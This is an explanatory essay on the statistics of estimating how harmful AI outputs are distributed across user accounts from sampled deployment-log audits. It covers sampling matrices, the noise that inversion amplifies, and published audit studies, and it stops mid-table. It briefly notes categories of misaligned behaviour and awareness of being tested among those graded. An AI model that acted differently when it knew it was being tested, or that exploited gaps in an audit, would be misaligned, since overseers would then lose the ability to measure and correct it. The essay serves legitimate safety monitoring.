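# Estimating the true distribution of harmful AI outputs from audited samples of deployment logs

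## Deployment logs, audits and the distribution to be recovered

A company that runs an AI model for the public usually checks only a small sample of the model's outputs. Estimating the true distribution of harmful outputs means using the ones found in that sample to estimate how many accounts received none, how many received one and how many received dozens. Most of the statistical mathematics for this is older than today's AI systems. It comes from the study of social networks and internet traffic, where researchers also had to estimate how counts were distributed across a large population from a sample of the things counted.

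An output is one response or action of the model, the smallest thing an auditor can label. The unit for counting harmful outputs is the account, but it can also be a conversation or an agent session, in which the model uses software tools to carry out a task.

### What a log holds, and why auditors see only part of it

A deployment log is the stored record of a deployed model's conversations or agent runs. It consists mainly of users' prompts and the model's outputs, often with other data attached. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the logs the company keeps to detect abuse of its API may also contain the results of automatic classifiers.

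Such logs are too large for people to read in full. Using OpenAI's figures, Gizmodo put ChatGPT's traffic in 2025 at about 18 billion messages a week. At one minute per message, judging them all would take about 7.5 million people working full time. Other models therefore do most of the labelling. The grader is the person or model that labels an audited output as harmful or not. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. They had it label only the last response in each conversation, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

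Graders of this kind also use computing time, which can be reduced by having a small model filter the conversations before a larger one grades them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used this method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and the larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. Both models were checked against human labels. The larger model came within one step of the human rating more than 95% of the time, which is a looser test than exact agreement, and the small model passed on almost 90% of the conversations it should have.

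Privacy is another reason for auditing a sample. In a copyright case against OpenAI, the plaintiffs asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of ChatGPT logs that the company retained. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million, at most about one in a thousand, stripped of identifying details. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the judge counted the smaller number of logs among the safeguards for users. Safety researchers inside the companies work under limits too. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Their pipeline also deleted the identifiers that link a conversation to an account. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts. Both studies can therefore estimate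 how common a behaviour is among outputs or conversations, but not the number of harmful outputs per account.

Auditors can sample only the logs that still exist. OpenAI keeps its abuse logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its automatic systems flag them as breaching its usage policy, so where ordinary chats are deleted sooner, flagged chats will be overrepresented in older logs. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep eligible customers' prompts and responses after processing a request. Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its Fable 5 model, on the ground that some misuse becomes visible only across several requests. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company dropped this requirement in less than three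 months, after businesses in regulated industries objected. Auditors cannot use a sample to draw conclusions about outputs that had no chance of entering it unless they assume that those outputs resemble the rest.

### Three things one might want to know

An auditor who asks how much harm a log contains may be after any of three quantities.

The average rate is the number of harmful outputs divided by the number of all outputs. The count distribution is a list, N = (N_0, N_1, ..., N_M), in which N_j is the number of accounts with exactly j harmful outputs and M is the largest count in any account. An account's propensity, written θ, is the probability that an output in that account is harmful. Propensities differ between accounts because people ask for different things, and the distribution of propensities describes this variation.

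Suppose a log of one million outputs contains 1,000 harmful ones. The average rate is 0.1% whether they come from 1,000 accounts with one each or from ten accounts with 100 each. If they are spread out, ordinary use is occasionally triggering a fault, and the sensible response is to change the model rather than shut down accounts. If they all come from ten accounts, someone should review those accounts. Their owners may be extracting forbidden material, or they may be people in distress whom the model keeps answering badly.

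There is some reason to expect harmful outputs to be concentrated among certain users. In its post on the Claude study, Anthropic reports that the troubling patterns most often involve individual users who actively and repeatedly seek guidance on personal decisions. It adds that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. But "repeatedly" can only mean within one conversation, because single transcripts don't show whether the same people came back the next day. Anthropic names user-level study as a next step. Accounts also don't correspond exactly to people. OpenAI points out in its post on data retention that bad actors may coordinate across accounts, which would make the harm look more scattered than it is.

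Even two summary figures together do not determine the count distribution. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are signs of distress rather than harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same. Gizmodo converted the percentages into about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages, a little over three messages per person. Those totals would fit nearly everyone in the group sending three or four messages, but they would also fit 550,000 people sending one each and the other 10,000 sending 125 each. The average itself is imprecise because OpenAI rounded the share of messages to one significant digit.

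An account's count of harmful outputs also doesn't determine its propensity to produce them. An account with one harmful output among 10 has the same count as an account with one among 1,000, but the natural estimate of the first account's propensity is a hundred times higher. Accounts with equal propensities can also have different counts by chance. If every account had 100 outputs and a propensity of 1%, and each output were an independent draw, about 37% of accounts would have no harmful outputs, another 37% would have one, and the remaining 26% would have two or more. Someone who saw only the counts might wrongly conclude that about a quarter of the accounts had a higher propensity than the rest.

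A count of zero harmful outputs is weak evidence that the propensity to produce them is zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) demonstrates this for queries rather than accounts. Its experiment gave several models 313 harmful requests. With one output per request, all but one of the models answered fewer than 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 outputs per request, 6 to 60 times as many requests drew at least one harmful answer. Many requests therefore had a small but nonzero chance of a harmful answer that a single output did not reveal.

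Whether to estimate counts or propensities depends on the decision being made. Counts are enough to show who has already received harmful outputs and how many, and a complete audit with a perfect grader would recover them exactly. Forecasting what will happen when the same people use the model ten times as much requires propensities, which must be inferred even after a complete audit.

### How sampling distorts the counts

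The sampling design is the rule that fixes each output's or account's chance of entering the audit. In the simplest design the auditor inspects each output independently with the same probability p, the sampling rate. Statisticians call this thinning. An account with j harmful outputs then shows some number i of them in the sample, anywhere from none to all j, and the probability of seeing exactly i is

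C(j, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ʲ⁻ⁱ

This is the binomial distribution. The factor pⁱ is the chance that the audit catches i particular harmful outputs, and (1 − p)ʲ⁻ⁱ is the chance that it misses the other j − i. The formula includes C(j, i), the number of ways to choose i outputs from j, because the audit could catch any i of them.

The expectation and variance of this distribution matter for recovery. The expectation, the average of i over many imagined repetitions of the audit, is jp. The variance, the average squared distance from the expectation, is jp(1 − p). Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far i typically falls from the expectation. For an account with 100 harmful outputs and a sampling rate of 10%, the expectation is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. For an account with one harmful output, the expectation is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, three times the expectation.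 Small counts are therefore noisier relative to their expectation, and most accounts with any harmful outputs may well have small counts.

Thinning requires only that the auditor's choices be independent. The harmful outputs themselves can depend on each other, and they probably do, since Sharma and colleagues found that in most of their groups of reality-distorting conversations the problem worsened as the conversation went on. An estimate of propensities that treats each output as a separate draw does require the outputs to be independent.

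An audit of 10% of outputs should find about 100 of the 1,000 harmful ones under either arrangement. If they are spread across 1,000 accounts, about 100 accounts will show one harmful output each and the other 900 will show none. If they are concentrated in ten accounts, all ten will almost certainly appear in the sample, with about ten harmful outputs each, so the auditor can easily tell the two arrangements apart. At a sampling rate of one in a thousand, this difference disappears because the sample will most likely contain no harmful outputs, or one or two in separate accounts, under either arrangement.

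Real logs mix accounts that have few harmful outputs with accounts that have many, which makes the distortion from sampling hard to recognize. Suppose that 900 accounts have one harmful output and 100 have five. At a sampling rate of 10%, we should expect about 869 of these 1,000 accounts to show no harmful outputs, 123 to show one and 8 to show two or more. Taken at face value, the sample suggests that only 131 accounts had harmful outputs and that few of them had more than one. But about 33 of the 123 accounts that show one harmful output actually had five, and nothing in the sample distinguishes them from the other 90.

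Recovery is conceivable because the distortion follows a known rule. The binomial probabilities depend only on j and p, and the auditor chose p. For any proposed count distribution N, one can therefore calculate the expected value of the observed distribution N* = (N*_0, N*_1, ...) as E[N*] = PN, where the sampling matrix P holds the probabilities. One then looks for the N that best explains the sample. If no account could have more than one harmful output, one could simply divide the number of accounts showing a harmful output by p. When accounts can have more, one has to estimate how many of the accounts showing a single harmful output had only one, how many had five, how many had fifty, and so on, and small chance variations in the sample can make these estimates very inaccurate.

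### Vertices, flows and accounts

The problem first arose with networks. A network consists of vertices, such as people, joined by edges, such as friendships, and the degree of a vertex is the number of its edges. Someone who sees only part of a network will usually miss some edges of most vertices, which distorts the observed distribution of degrees. Ove Frank, a statistician at Lund in Sweden, laid the foundations in 1971. Granovetter (1976), in *Network sampling*, called that work pathbreaking, mainly because it showed that fairly standard methods of statistical inference could deal with sampled networks. According to Kolaczyk (2013), Frank proposed in 1978 to recover the true degrees by inverting the matrix P.

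In the 2000s, engineers faced a similar problem with internet traffic. Data travel in packets, and the packets of one transfer form a flow. Busy routers lacked the capacity to record every packet, so they recorded a sample, and researchers tried to estimate from it how many flows had one packet, two, or thousands.

Zhang, Kolaczyk and Spencer (2015), in *Estimating Network Degree Distributions Under Sampling*, returned to Frank's question for online social networks, some of which had more than 100 million members and were impractical to query in full. They treated it as an inverse problem, in which causes are calculated from observed effects. They explained why direct inversion tends to fail, proposed a more stable estimator, and tested it on communities within the Friendster, Orkut and LiveJournal networks.

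In AI logs, an account corresponds to a vertex or a flow, and its harmful outputs correspond to edges or packets. Flows are the closer match in that a harmful output belongs to one account, just as a packet belongs to one flow, whereas an edge has two ends and under some designs is seen only if both are in the sample. The network is the better model when it comes to the total number of accounts. Zhang and colleagues assume that the total number of vertices is known, which is reasonable for the owner of a network and equally so for a developer, who knows how many accounts it has. A flow with no packet in the sample leaves no trace, so the sample doesn't show how many flows there were.

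Neither field had anything quite like the grader, since identifying a packet takes no judgment. The counts may also differ in shape. Zhang and colleagues rely on degree distributions being fairly smooth, which is plausible because friendships are common. Harmful outputs are rare, so their distribution over accounts is likely to have a very large spike at zero and a thin, irregular tail. Success with friendships is therefore only modest evidence that the same estimator would work well for harmful outputs.

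## The sampling matrix and why inverting it amplifies noise

The equation E[N*] = PN takes only a few lines to derive. An account with j harmful outputs shows i of them in the sample with probability P(i, j). Adding these probabilities over every account in the log gives the expected number of accounts that show i. Since N_j accounts share the count j, they contribute N_j equal terms, and the sum becomes

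E[N*_i] = P(i, 0)·N_0 + P(i, 1)·N_1 + ... + P(i, M)·N_M

There is one such line for each i, and together the lines make up the matrix equation. Column j of P gives the probability of each observed count for an account with j harmful outputs. Row i gives the probability of observing a count of i for each possible true count.

The derivation treats the log as fixed and only the auditor's selection as random, which statisticians call a design-based approach. Zhang and colleagues use it for networks and say its main advantage is that it requires no model of how the network formed. Likewise, an auditor needs no theory of why some accounts receive harmful outputs, but does need to know P, and therefore the sampling design.

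### Three designs and their matrices

In a whole-account audit, the auditor selects each account with probability p and reads everything in it. For an account with j harmful outputs, the auditor finds all j or doesn't read the account at all. The matrix has p along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere (P = pI). To invert it, the auditor divides the observed counts by p, so if a 10% audit finds 12 accounts with exactly three harmful outputs, the estimate for the whole log is 120 such accounts. Zhang and colleagues give the same matrix for ego-centric sampling, in which a researcher picks people at random and records all of each person's connections. The auditor only has to distinguish unread accounts from those that were read and found clean. This confusion can't arise with internet flows, because every flow has at least one packet.

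In a triggered audit, the auditor samples single outputs at rate p and, on finding a harmful one, reads the whole account it came from. The auditor misses an account with j harmful outputs only if the sample contains none of them, which has probability (1 − p)ʲ. For j of at least 1, the diagonal entry is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ʲ, and all entries off the diagonal are again zero. At a sampling rate of 10%, the entry is 0.1 for an account with one harmful output, 0.41 for an account with five and 0.995 for an account with fifty. Accounts with many harmful outputs are therefore overrepresented among those the auditor reads, but dividing the observed number of accounts at each j by the entry for that j corrects this. Clean accounts never trigger a reading, so the auditor estimates N_0 by subtracting the other estimates from the total number of accounts.

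The closest network design is one-wave snowball sampling, which starts from randomly chosen vertices and adds all their neighbours. A vertex with j neighbours can enter the sample in j + 1 ways, through each neighbour or through its own selection, so the exponent in the network matrix is j + 1. An account can be selected directly only if the auditor also opens some accounts at random.

Under thinning, the auditor labels each sampled output and looks no further. If no account has more than two harmful outputs, the sampling matrix is:

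| | True count 0 | True count 1 | True count 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows 0 | 1 | 1 − p | (1 − p)² |
| Shows 1 | 0 | p | 2p(1 − p) |
| Shows 2 | 0 | 0 | p² |

The entries below the diagonal are zero because a sample cannot contain more harmful outputs than the account does. Each column adds up to 1 because every account's sample contains some number of harmful outputs, possibly zero.

Two of the network designs have nearly the same matrix. In induced subgraph sampling, the researcher picks vertices and sees only the edges between them. A vertex's edges can be seen only if the vertex itself is picked, which multiplies every entry by a further p. In incident subgraph sampling, the researcher picks edges and doesn't see vertices with no picked edge, so the matrix has no row for zero. A developer can count the accounts with no harmful outputs in the audited sample, so its matrix keeps that row.

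Internet engineers can sometimes also learn how many flows their sample missed. In *Fisher Information in Flow Size Distribution Estimation*, Tune and Veitch (2011) proposed counting every packet that opens a connection, which gives the total number of flows, including the missed ones. They proved that knowing this total lowers the smallest variance an unbiased estimator can reach. The gain does not carry over to AI logs. Every flow has at least one packet, so the number of missed flows adds an equation without adding an unknown. With AI logs, the extra equation also adds an unknown, N_0, because many accounts have no harmful outputs and N_0 is the number of those accounts.

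### The exact inverse of thinning

Thinning has an exact inverse, and the formula for it is surprisingly simple: replace p by 1/p. The entry in row i and column j becomes

C(j, i) · (1/p)ⁱ · (1 − 1/p)ʲ⁻ⁱ

Thinning a log at rate p and then at rate r is the same as thinning it once at rate pr, because a harmful output survives both rounds with probability pr. The algebra holds for any number r, and setting r = 1/p gives a combined rate of 1, at which no outputs are lost. The inverse of the sampling matrix is therefore the same matrix with p replaced by 1/p. No real audit can have a sampling rate above 1. Because the factor 1 − 1/p is negative, the entries of the inverse alternate in sign along each row.

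Multiplying the observed distribution by this inverse gives the naive estimator, P⁻¹N*. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals N. But an auditor has only one sample, and the estimate from it can be very far from N.

The row for N_0 shows how. At a sampling rate of 10%, the naive estimate of the number of clean accounts is

N*_0 − 9N*_1 + 81N*_2 − 729N*_3 + 6,561N*_4 − 59,049N*_5 + ...

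A single account that shows five harmful outputs lowers the estimate by about 59,000 accounts. Moitra and Saks (2013), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Lossy Population Recovery*, found the same weights in a problem from theoretical computer science, recovering a population of binary strings from copies with randomly erased positions. The weights are powers of −(1 − p)/p. None exceeds 1 in size if p is at least one half, but below one half they grow exponentially with the number of harmful outputs an account shows. An auditor who reads half of all outputs can therefore estimate the number of clean accounts by direct inversion without amplifying the noise much. The weights for the other counts can still exceed 1 at p = 0.5. For example, an account that shows five harmful outputs adds 32 to the estimate of N_5.

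The naive estimator also never assigns an account a true count above the highest observed count. Suppose an account has 100 harmful outputs, and ten of them appear in a 10% sample. A sensible guess of its true count would be around 100. The inverse instead treats the account as having exactly ten harmful outputs, all of which happened to be sampled. The probability of that is one in ten billion, so the estimator adds ten billion accounts with ten harmful outputs. It offsets them with minus 90 billion accounts with nine, and so on down to zero. The total is still one account and 100 harmful outputs.

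### A two-bin example

An example small enough to work by hand shows the same effect with more ordinary numbers. The accounts with a given count form a bin. In a log of 10,000 accounts, 9,100 have no harmful outputs, 800 have one and 100 have two, for a total of 1,000 harmful outputs. The auditor samples 10% of outputs.

An account with one harmful output shows it with probability 0.1. An account with two shows exactly one with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and both with probability 0.01. The expected observations are

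E[N*_1] = 0.1 × 800 + 0.18 × 100 = 98

E[N*_2] = 0.01 × 100 = 1

Solving these equations backwards starts with the upper bin. Each account that shows two harmful outputs stands for 100 accounts that have two, because only one in a hundred of them shows both. Those 100 accounts should also have supplied 18 of the accounts that show one. The auditor subtracts these 18 and multiplies what remains by ten:

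Estimated N_2 = 100 × N*_2

Estimated N_1 = 10 × (N*_1 − 18 × N*_2) = 10 × N*_1 − 180 × N*_2

If the sample happens to match its expectation, the answer is exactly right. But the expected number of accounts showing two is only 1, and the actual number could easily be 0 or 3. In the table, N*_1 stays at 98 and N*_2 varies.

| Accounts showing two | Estimated N_1 | Estimated N_2 | Accounts with any harmful output | Total harmful outputs |
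|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| 1 | 800 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 440 | 300 | 740 | 1,040 |
| 6 | −100 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |

Two extra accounts in the upper bin, out of 10,000, cut the estimate of N_1 almost in half. Six accounts in that bin make the estimate negative, which is impossible for a count. In about 37% of audits, the sample will contain no account showing two harmful outputs, and the auditor would conclude that no account had two, when 100 did. The sample will contain exactly one such account in another 37% of audits, three or more in about 8%, and six or more in only about one in 1,900.

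The estimated total moves much less, from 980 to 1,100, because the errors in the two bins have opposite signs and mostly cancel. Each additional account showing two removes 180 accounts with one harmful output from the estimate and adds 100 accounts with two, which raises the total by only 20 harmful outputs.

### The condition number

The condition number measures this sensitivity as the largest factor by which solving the equations can magnify a relative error in the data. Calculating it requires a measure of the size of a list of numbers, and the easiest here is the 1-norm, which is the sum of the entries' absolute values. The condition number is the largest factor by which P can multiply a list's size, times the largest factor by which P's inverse can.

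In the 1-norm, the most a matrix can stretch a list equals its largest column sum, again ignoring signs. Every column of the thinning matrix adds up to 1. In the inverse, ignoring signs turns 1 − 1/p into 1/p − 1, and by the binomial theorem column j adds up to

(1/p + 1/p − 1)ʲ = (2/p − 1)ʲ

The last column has the largest sum, so the condition number of thinning, with the zero bin included, is (2/p − 1)ᴹ. For the two-bin log, this is 19² = 361. Moving two accounts from the zero bin to the bin for two changes the entries of N* by a total of 4 and the entries of the estimate by a total of 720, which is 180 times as much. This is about half the worst case because an account that enters one bin has to leave another.

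The other two designs have diagonal matrices, so their condition number is the largest diagonal entry divided by the smallest. For a whole-account audit it is 1, the best possible value. For a triggered audit it is (1 − (1 − p)ᴹ)/p over the bins from 1 to M. This never exceeds 1/p, however large M is, and it is close to M when the sampling rate is very low.

| Sampling rate p | Largest count M | Whole-account audit | Triggered audit | Thinning |
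|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 1.9 | 243 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.5 billion |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 4.1 | 2.5 million |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 8.8 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.01 | 5 | 1 | 4.9 | 310 billion |
| 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 18 | 9 × 10⁴⁵ |

The large figures under thinning come partly from low sampling rates and partly from the binomial coefficients. The Pascal matrix, a triangular table of binomial coefficients, involves no sampling rate, yet *Optimal interval length for the collocation of the Newton basis* (2017) gives its condition number as 4ⁿ when the coefficients run from 0 to n.

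A large condition number describes the worst case, and a particular sample may do better, but that is little reassurance when the number has 26 digits. Zhang and colleagues note that studies of online social networks typically sample 10–20% of a network whose maximum degree is in the hundreds or thousands. They consider the matrix effectively impossible to invert under those conditions. It would be no easier to invert for an AI log in which a few accounts have hundreds of harmful outputs.

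### Why the estimates oscillate

In the two-bin table, the estimate for one bin rises as the other falls. With more bins, the naive estimates tend to swing up and down from one count to the next. Zhang and colleagues show this in a random network of 100 vertices and 500 edges, even at a sampling rate of 60%, which is far higher than most auditors could manage.

A simple pair of logs explains the swings. Log A has 5,000 accounts with one harmful output, 10,000 with three and 1,000 with five. Log B has 1,000 accounts with none, 10,000 with two and 5,000 with four. Both have 16,000 accounts and 40,000 harmful outputs, but no per-account count appears in both. If an auditor samples 10% of outputs from each log, the expected number of accounts in each bin differs by at most 0.1 between the two samples. About 3,258 accounts should show one harmful output in either sample, with a standard deviation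 of about 50, so the difference is far too small to notice.

Logs A and B come from a general rule. A count distribution can be written as a polynomial, N_0 + N_1x + N_2x² + ..., in which each x stands for a harmful output. Thinning keeps a harmful output with probability p and removes it with probability 1 − p, so it replaces every x with (1 − p) + px. This turns x − 1 into p(x − 1), and therefore (x − 1)ᵏ into pᵏ(x − 1)ᵏ. For k = 5, the coefficients of (x − 1)⁵, starting from the constant term, are −1, 5, −10, 10, −5 and 1. Subtracting log B's counts from log A's gives these coefficients multiplied by 1,000, and thinning at a sampling rate of 10% shrinks that difference by a factor of 100,000.

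An eigenvector of a matrix is a shape that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The eigenvalues of thinning are 1, p, p², …, pᴹ, and the entries of each eigenvector alternate in sign. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for induced subgraph sampling, where an additional factor of p makes the eigenvalues run from p to pᴹ⁺¹.

The effect of the inverse on noise is easier to describe with perpendicular shapes, because any distribution splits into them without overlap. The eigenvectors of the thinning matrix are not perpendicular, but the singular value decomposition provides perpendicular shapes for any matrix. It writes P as UDVᵀ, where the columns of V are one set of perpendicular shapes v_k, called right singular vectors, and the columns of U are a second set u_k, called left singular vectors. D is a diagonal matrix of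 positive numbers d_k, the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. If the true distribution contains some amount of v_k, the expected observed distribution contains d_k times that amount of u_k.

The naive estimator inverts the sampling matrix. For each k, it measures how much of u_k the observed distribution contains, divides by d_k, and adds that amount of v_k to the estimate. Sampling noise contains a little of every u_k. If d_k is 0.001, the division makes the noise along u_k a thousand times larger, and the estimator adds it to the estimate as a multiple of v_k.

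The smallest case, in which no account has more than one harmful output, already has this pattern. With p = 0.1, the singular values are about 1.35 and 0.074. The two bins have the same sign in the shape that belongs to the larger value and opposite signs in the shape that belongs to the smaller one. Thinning therefore preserves information about the bins' combined size much better than information about the difference between them.

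With more bins, each singular vector has one more sign change than the one before it, in order of decreasing singular value. This follows from a classical theorem of Gantmacher and Krein, which *Cone-theoretic generalization of total positivity* (2013) restates and extends. The theorem applies to strictly totally positive matrices, in which every square submatrix, formed by choosing some rows and equally many columns, has a positive determinant. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has no sign changes, the next has exactly one, the next has two, and so on.

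The theorem applies to PᵀP, though not to P itself, which has zeros below its diagonal. The eigenvectors of PᵀP are the right singular vectors of P, and its eigenvalues are the squares of P's singular values. P is a Pascal matrix with its rows and columns multiplied by positive numbers, so none of its smaller determinants is negative. Each smaller determinant of PᵀP is a sum of products of smaller determinants of P, and at least one of those products is positive, so the sum is positive. Therefore, for M = 5, the shape with the smallest singular value changes sign five times, once at each step from zero to five.

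A more intuitive reason is also that, at a sampling rate of 10%, accounts with four, five and six harmful outputs look very similar, mostly showing zero or one in the sample. Replacing some accounts that have five with equal numbers that have four and six would therefore hardly change the sample, whereas a smooth shift of many accounts from low counts to high ones would change it a great deal.

Zhang and colleagues could not find a formula for the singular vectors of their matrix, so they computed them for a maximum degree of 20 and a sampling rate of 20%. The right singular vectors looked like waves of rising frequency, spread over the full range of degrees. The left singular vectors were concentrated on a narrower range, which moved from low observed degrees to high ones as the singular values fell. In an audit, the estimate of the count distribution's fine detail would therefore depend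 largely on the accounts that show the most harmful outputs, and there are usually very few of these. The two-bin example shows the same dependence on a small scale, with a single account showing two harmful outputs.

Thinning preserves the broad outline of the distribution. Tune and Veitch describe a similar pattern in internet traffic, where sampling packets lets researchers recover the tail of the distribution of flow sizes but obscures the details of small flows. An auditor can likewise expect to learn that some accounts have around a hundred harmful outputs, even when the sample can't show how many accounts have one, two or three. Stabilised estimators, such as the penalised one that Zhang and colleagues propose, rely on the smooth shapes and suppress the others.

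The usual condition number, which measures how unstable the inversion is, is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. Zhang and colleagues define it this way, but the value they give for induced subgraph sampling, p⁻ᴹ, is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The two ratios agree for a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, but for a triangular matrix the ratio of singular values can be much larger. The smallest singular value is the smallest factor by which P scales any shape, so it is at most pᴹ, the smallest eigenvalue. The largest singular value is at least 1 under thinning, so p⁻ᴹ is a lower bound on the condition number. The same bound applies to the network matrix, because its extra factor p cancels from both ratios.

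For M = 1 and p = 0.1, the bound p⁻ᴹ is 10, but the true ratio of singular values is about 18. The gap widens quickly as M grows. The true ratio can differ from the 1-norm figure by at most a factor of M + 1, so for M = 5 and the same p it is above 410,000, while the bound is 100,000. For M = 20, the bound is too low by a factor of at least 17,000. The paper's conclusion still holds, since the inversion is even less stable than reported.

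### The noise in an audited sample

The harm from this magnification depends on how noisy the observed counts are. In a whole-account audit, each of the N_j accounts in bin j enters the sample independently with probability p. The observed number N*_j therefore has a binomial distribution with mean pN_j, and the bins vary independently of each other. The same holds for a triggered audit, with 1 − (1 − p)ʲ in place of p. Because accounts do not share outputs, their selections avoid the dependence that arises in snowball samples of networks, where two vertices can enter through the same neighbour.

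Under thinning, accounts from several true bins can land in the same observed bin. The variance of N*_i is the sum of P(i, j)(1 − P(i, j)) over all accounts. The counts in any two observed bins are negatively correlated, because an account that lands in one cannot land in the other. In the two-bin log, the correlation is about −0.02 between N*_1 and N*_2, and −0.99 between N*_0 and N*_1, because nearly every account that does not show exactly one harmful output shows none.

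When each account has only a small chance of landing in a bin, the number of accounts in that bin is approximately Poisson, so its variance is about equal to its mean. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for networks and checked it by simulation, using 1,000 vertices, 50,000 edges and a sampling rate of 5%. The approximation was reasonable for degrees not too far from the average. They replaced the Poisson distribution with a normal distribution whose variance has the same form, because this makes fitting faster and more stable.

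For harmful outputs, the Poisson approximation should work for the bins from 1 upwards at low sampling rates, but it fails for the zero bin. Clean accounts always fall in that bin, so they add to the mean of N*_0 but not to its variance. In the two-bin log, the mean is 9,901, so a Poisson model would give a standard deviation of about 100, but the true value is 9.3. The normal approximation is poor in the highest bins, where the expected number of accounts may be 1 or less. A normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 puts 16% of its probability below zero.

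Given these variances, the naive estimate of N_1 in the two-bin log has a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of about 203. More than three quarters of its variance comes from N*_2, a bin expected to contain one account. The estimate of N_2 has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of almost 100. The estimated total of 1,000 harmful outputs has a standard deviation of only 95.

More data reduces the relative error. If the log had 100 times as many accounts in every bin, the standard deviations would grow only tenfold, and the estimate of N_1 would be 80,000 give or take about 2,000. Direct inversion may well be good enough for a log in which no account has more than two harmful outputs, but the amount of data needed grows quickly with M. Estimating N_M to within about 10% takes an expected 100 accounts in the top observed bin, which requires about 100/pᴹ accounts that truly have M harmful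 outputs. At a sampling rate of 10%, this is 10,000 accounts for M = 2 and ten million for M = 5. A whole-account audit at the same rate involves about the same amount of reading, but would need only about 900 accounts with five harmful outputs to reach that precision.

### What the matrix takes for granted

These calculations assume that the auditor has the right matrix, and inverting it magnifies errors in the matrix as well as noise in the data. If the true sampling rate is 9% but the auditor believes it is 10%, the estimated total of harmful outputs will be 10% too low on average. The estimate for a top bin of M = 5 will be 41% too low on average, because the error compounds five times.

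The rate must also be the same for every output, or at least known for each. It varies if the sample favours conversations that an automatic system has flagged. It also varied in the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues, where only the last response in each conversation could be graded, so the rate for earlier responses was zero.

Thinning also requires the auditor to select each output independently. In a large log, drawing a fixed number of outputs at random is close enough, and taking every hundredth output may be too. Tune and Veitch treat periodic and random sampling of packets alike because earlier tests showed no practical difference between them. That finding depends on packets from many flows being mixed together, so it would be unsafe to rely on it for a log sorted by account.

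Sampling whole conversations is a more serious departure from thinning, and probably a common one. Suppose ten accounts each had five harmful outputs in a single conversation, and the auditor reads 10% of conversations. On average, one account will show all five outputs and the other nine will show none. An auditor who mistook this for thinning would calculate from that one account that 100,000 accounts had five harmful outputs. The auditor can avoid this error by counting harmful conversations instead of harmful outputs, or by using a matrix that describes how conversations enter the sample.

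Finally, the matrix does not account for labelling errors. Zhang and colleagues assume that they observe vertices and edges without error, and leave the case with errors to later work. A grader will sometimes call a harmless output harmful, which can move an account into a higher observed bin. In the two-bin log, one such error in an account that already shows a harmful output would raise the estimate of N_2 by 100 accounts and lower the estimate of N_1 by 190.

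## The average rate, which needs no inversion

In the two-bin example, the estimated total of harmful outputs was much steadier than the estimates for the separate bins. This estimate is the number of harmful outputs in the sample divided by p. An auditor who wants only the total, or the average rate, can do this division and ignore the sampling matrix.

### The total and its error

Let T be the number of harmful outputs in the log and X the number the auditor finds. Each of the T outputs enters the sample with probability p, so the expectation of X is pT, and X/p is an unbiased estimate of T. This holds however the harmful outputs are spread over accounts, because expectations add. Dividing X/p by the number of outputs in the log, which the developer knows, gives an estimate of the average rate.

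If the auditor selects outputs independently, X has a binomial distribution, and the standard deviation of X/p as a share of T is

√((1 − p) / (pT))

Since pT is the expected number of harmful outputs found, this relative error is about one divided by the square root of that number when p is small. The error is about 32% when the expected number is 10, 10% when it is 100, and 1% when it is 10,000. Reading more outputs reduces the error only by turning up more harmful ones, so measuring rare behaviour requires labelling many outputs. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, the auditor has to label ten million to find about 100.

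An auditor who finds no harmful outputs can still be 95% confident that the rate is below three divided by the sample size. For example, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a true rate of about 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one event in 100,000 samples.

Selecting outputs in groups leaves the estimate unbiased but can make it much less precise. Suppose ten accounts have 100 harmful outputs each. Thinning at a sampling rate of 10% estimates the total of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 95. Auditing whole accounts at the same rate raises the standard deviation to about 950, and 35% of such audits would miss all ten accounts and give an estimate of zero. The design with the best condition number for estimating the count distribution can therefore be a poor choice for estimating the total.

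### OpenAI's deployment simulations

The main published case of estimating average rates from a deployment log is the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues. It aimed to forecast, before a new model's release, how often the model would misbehave. The team drew user turns uniformly at random from conversations with the previous model and deleted everything after each one. The new model then wrote the next response, and graders labelled it. The forecast for each kind of misbehaviour was the share of responses that showed it. After the release, the team applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

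The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 the team forecast 20 categories, 11 of them disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content, and nine concerning misaligned behaviour or awareness of being tested. These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 turns:

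| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Realised rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
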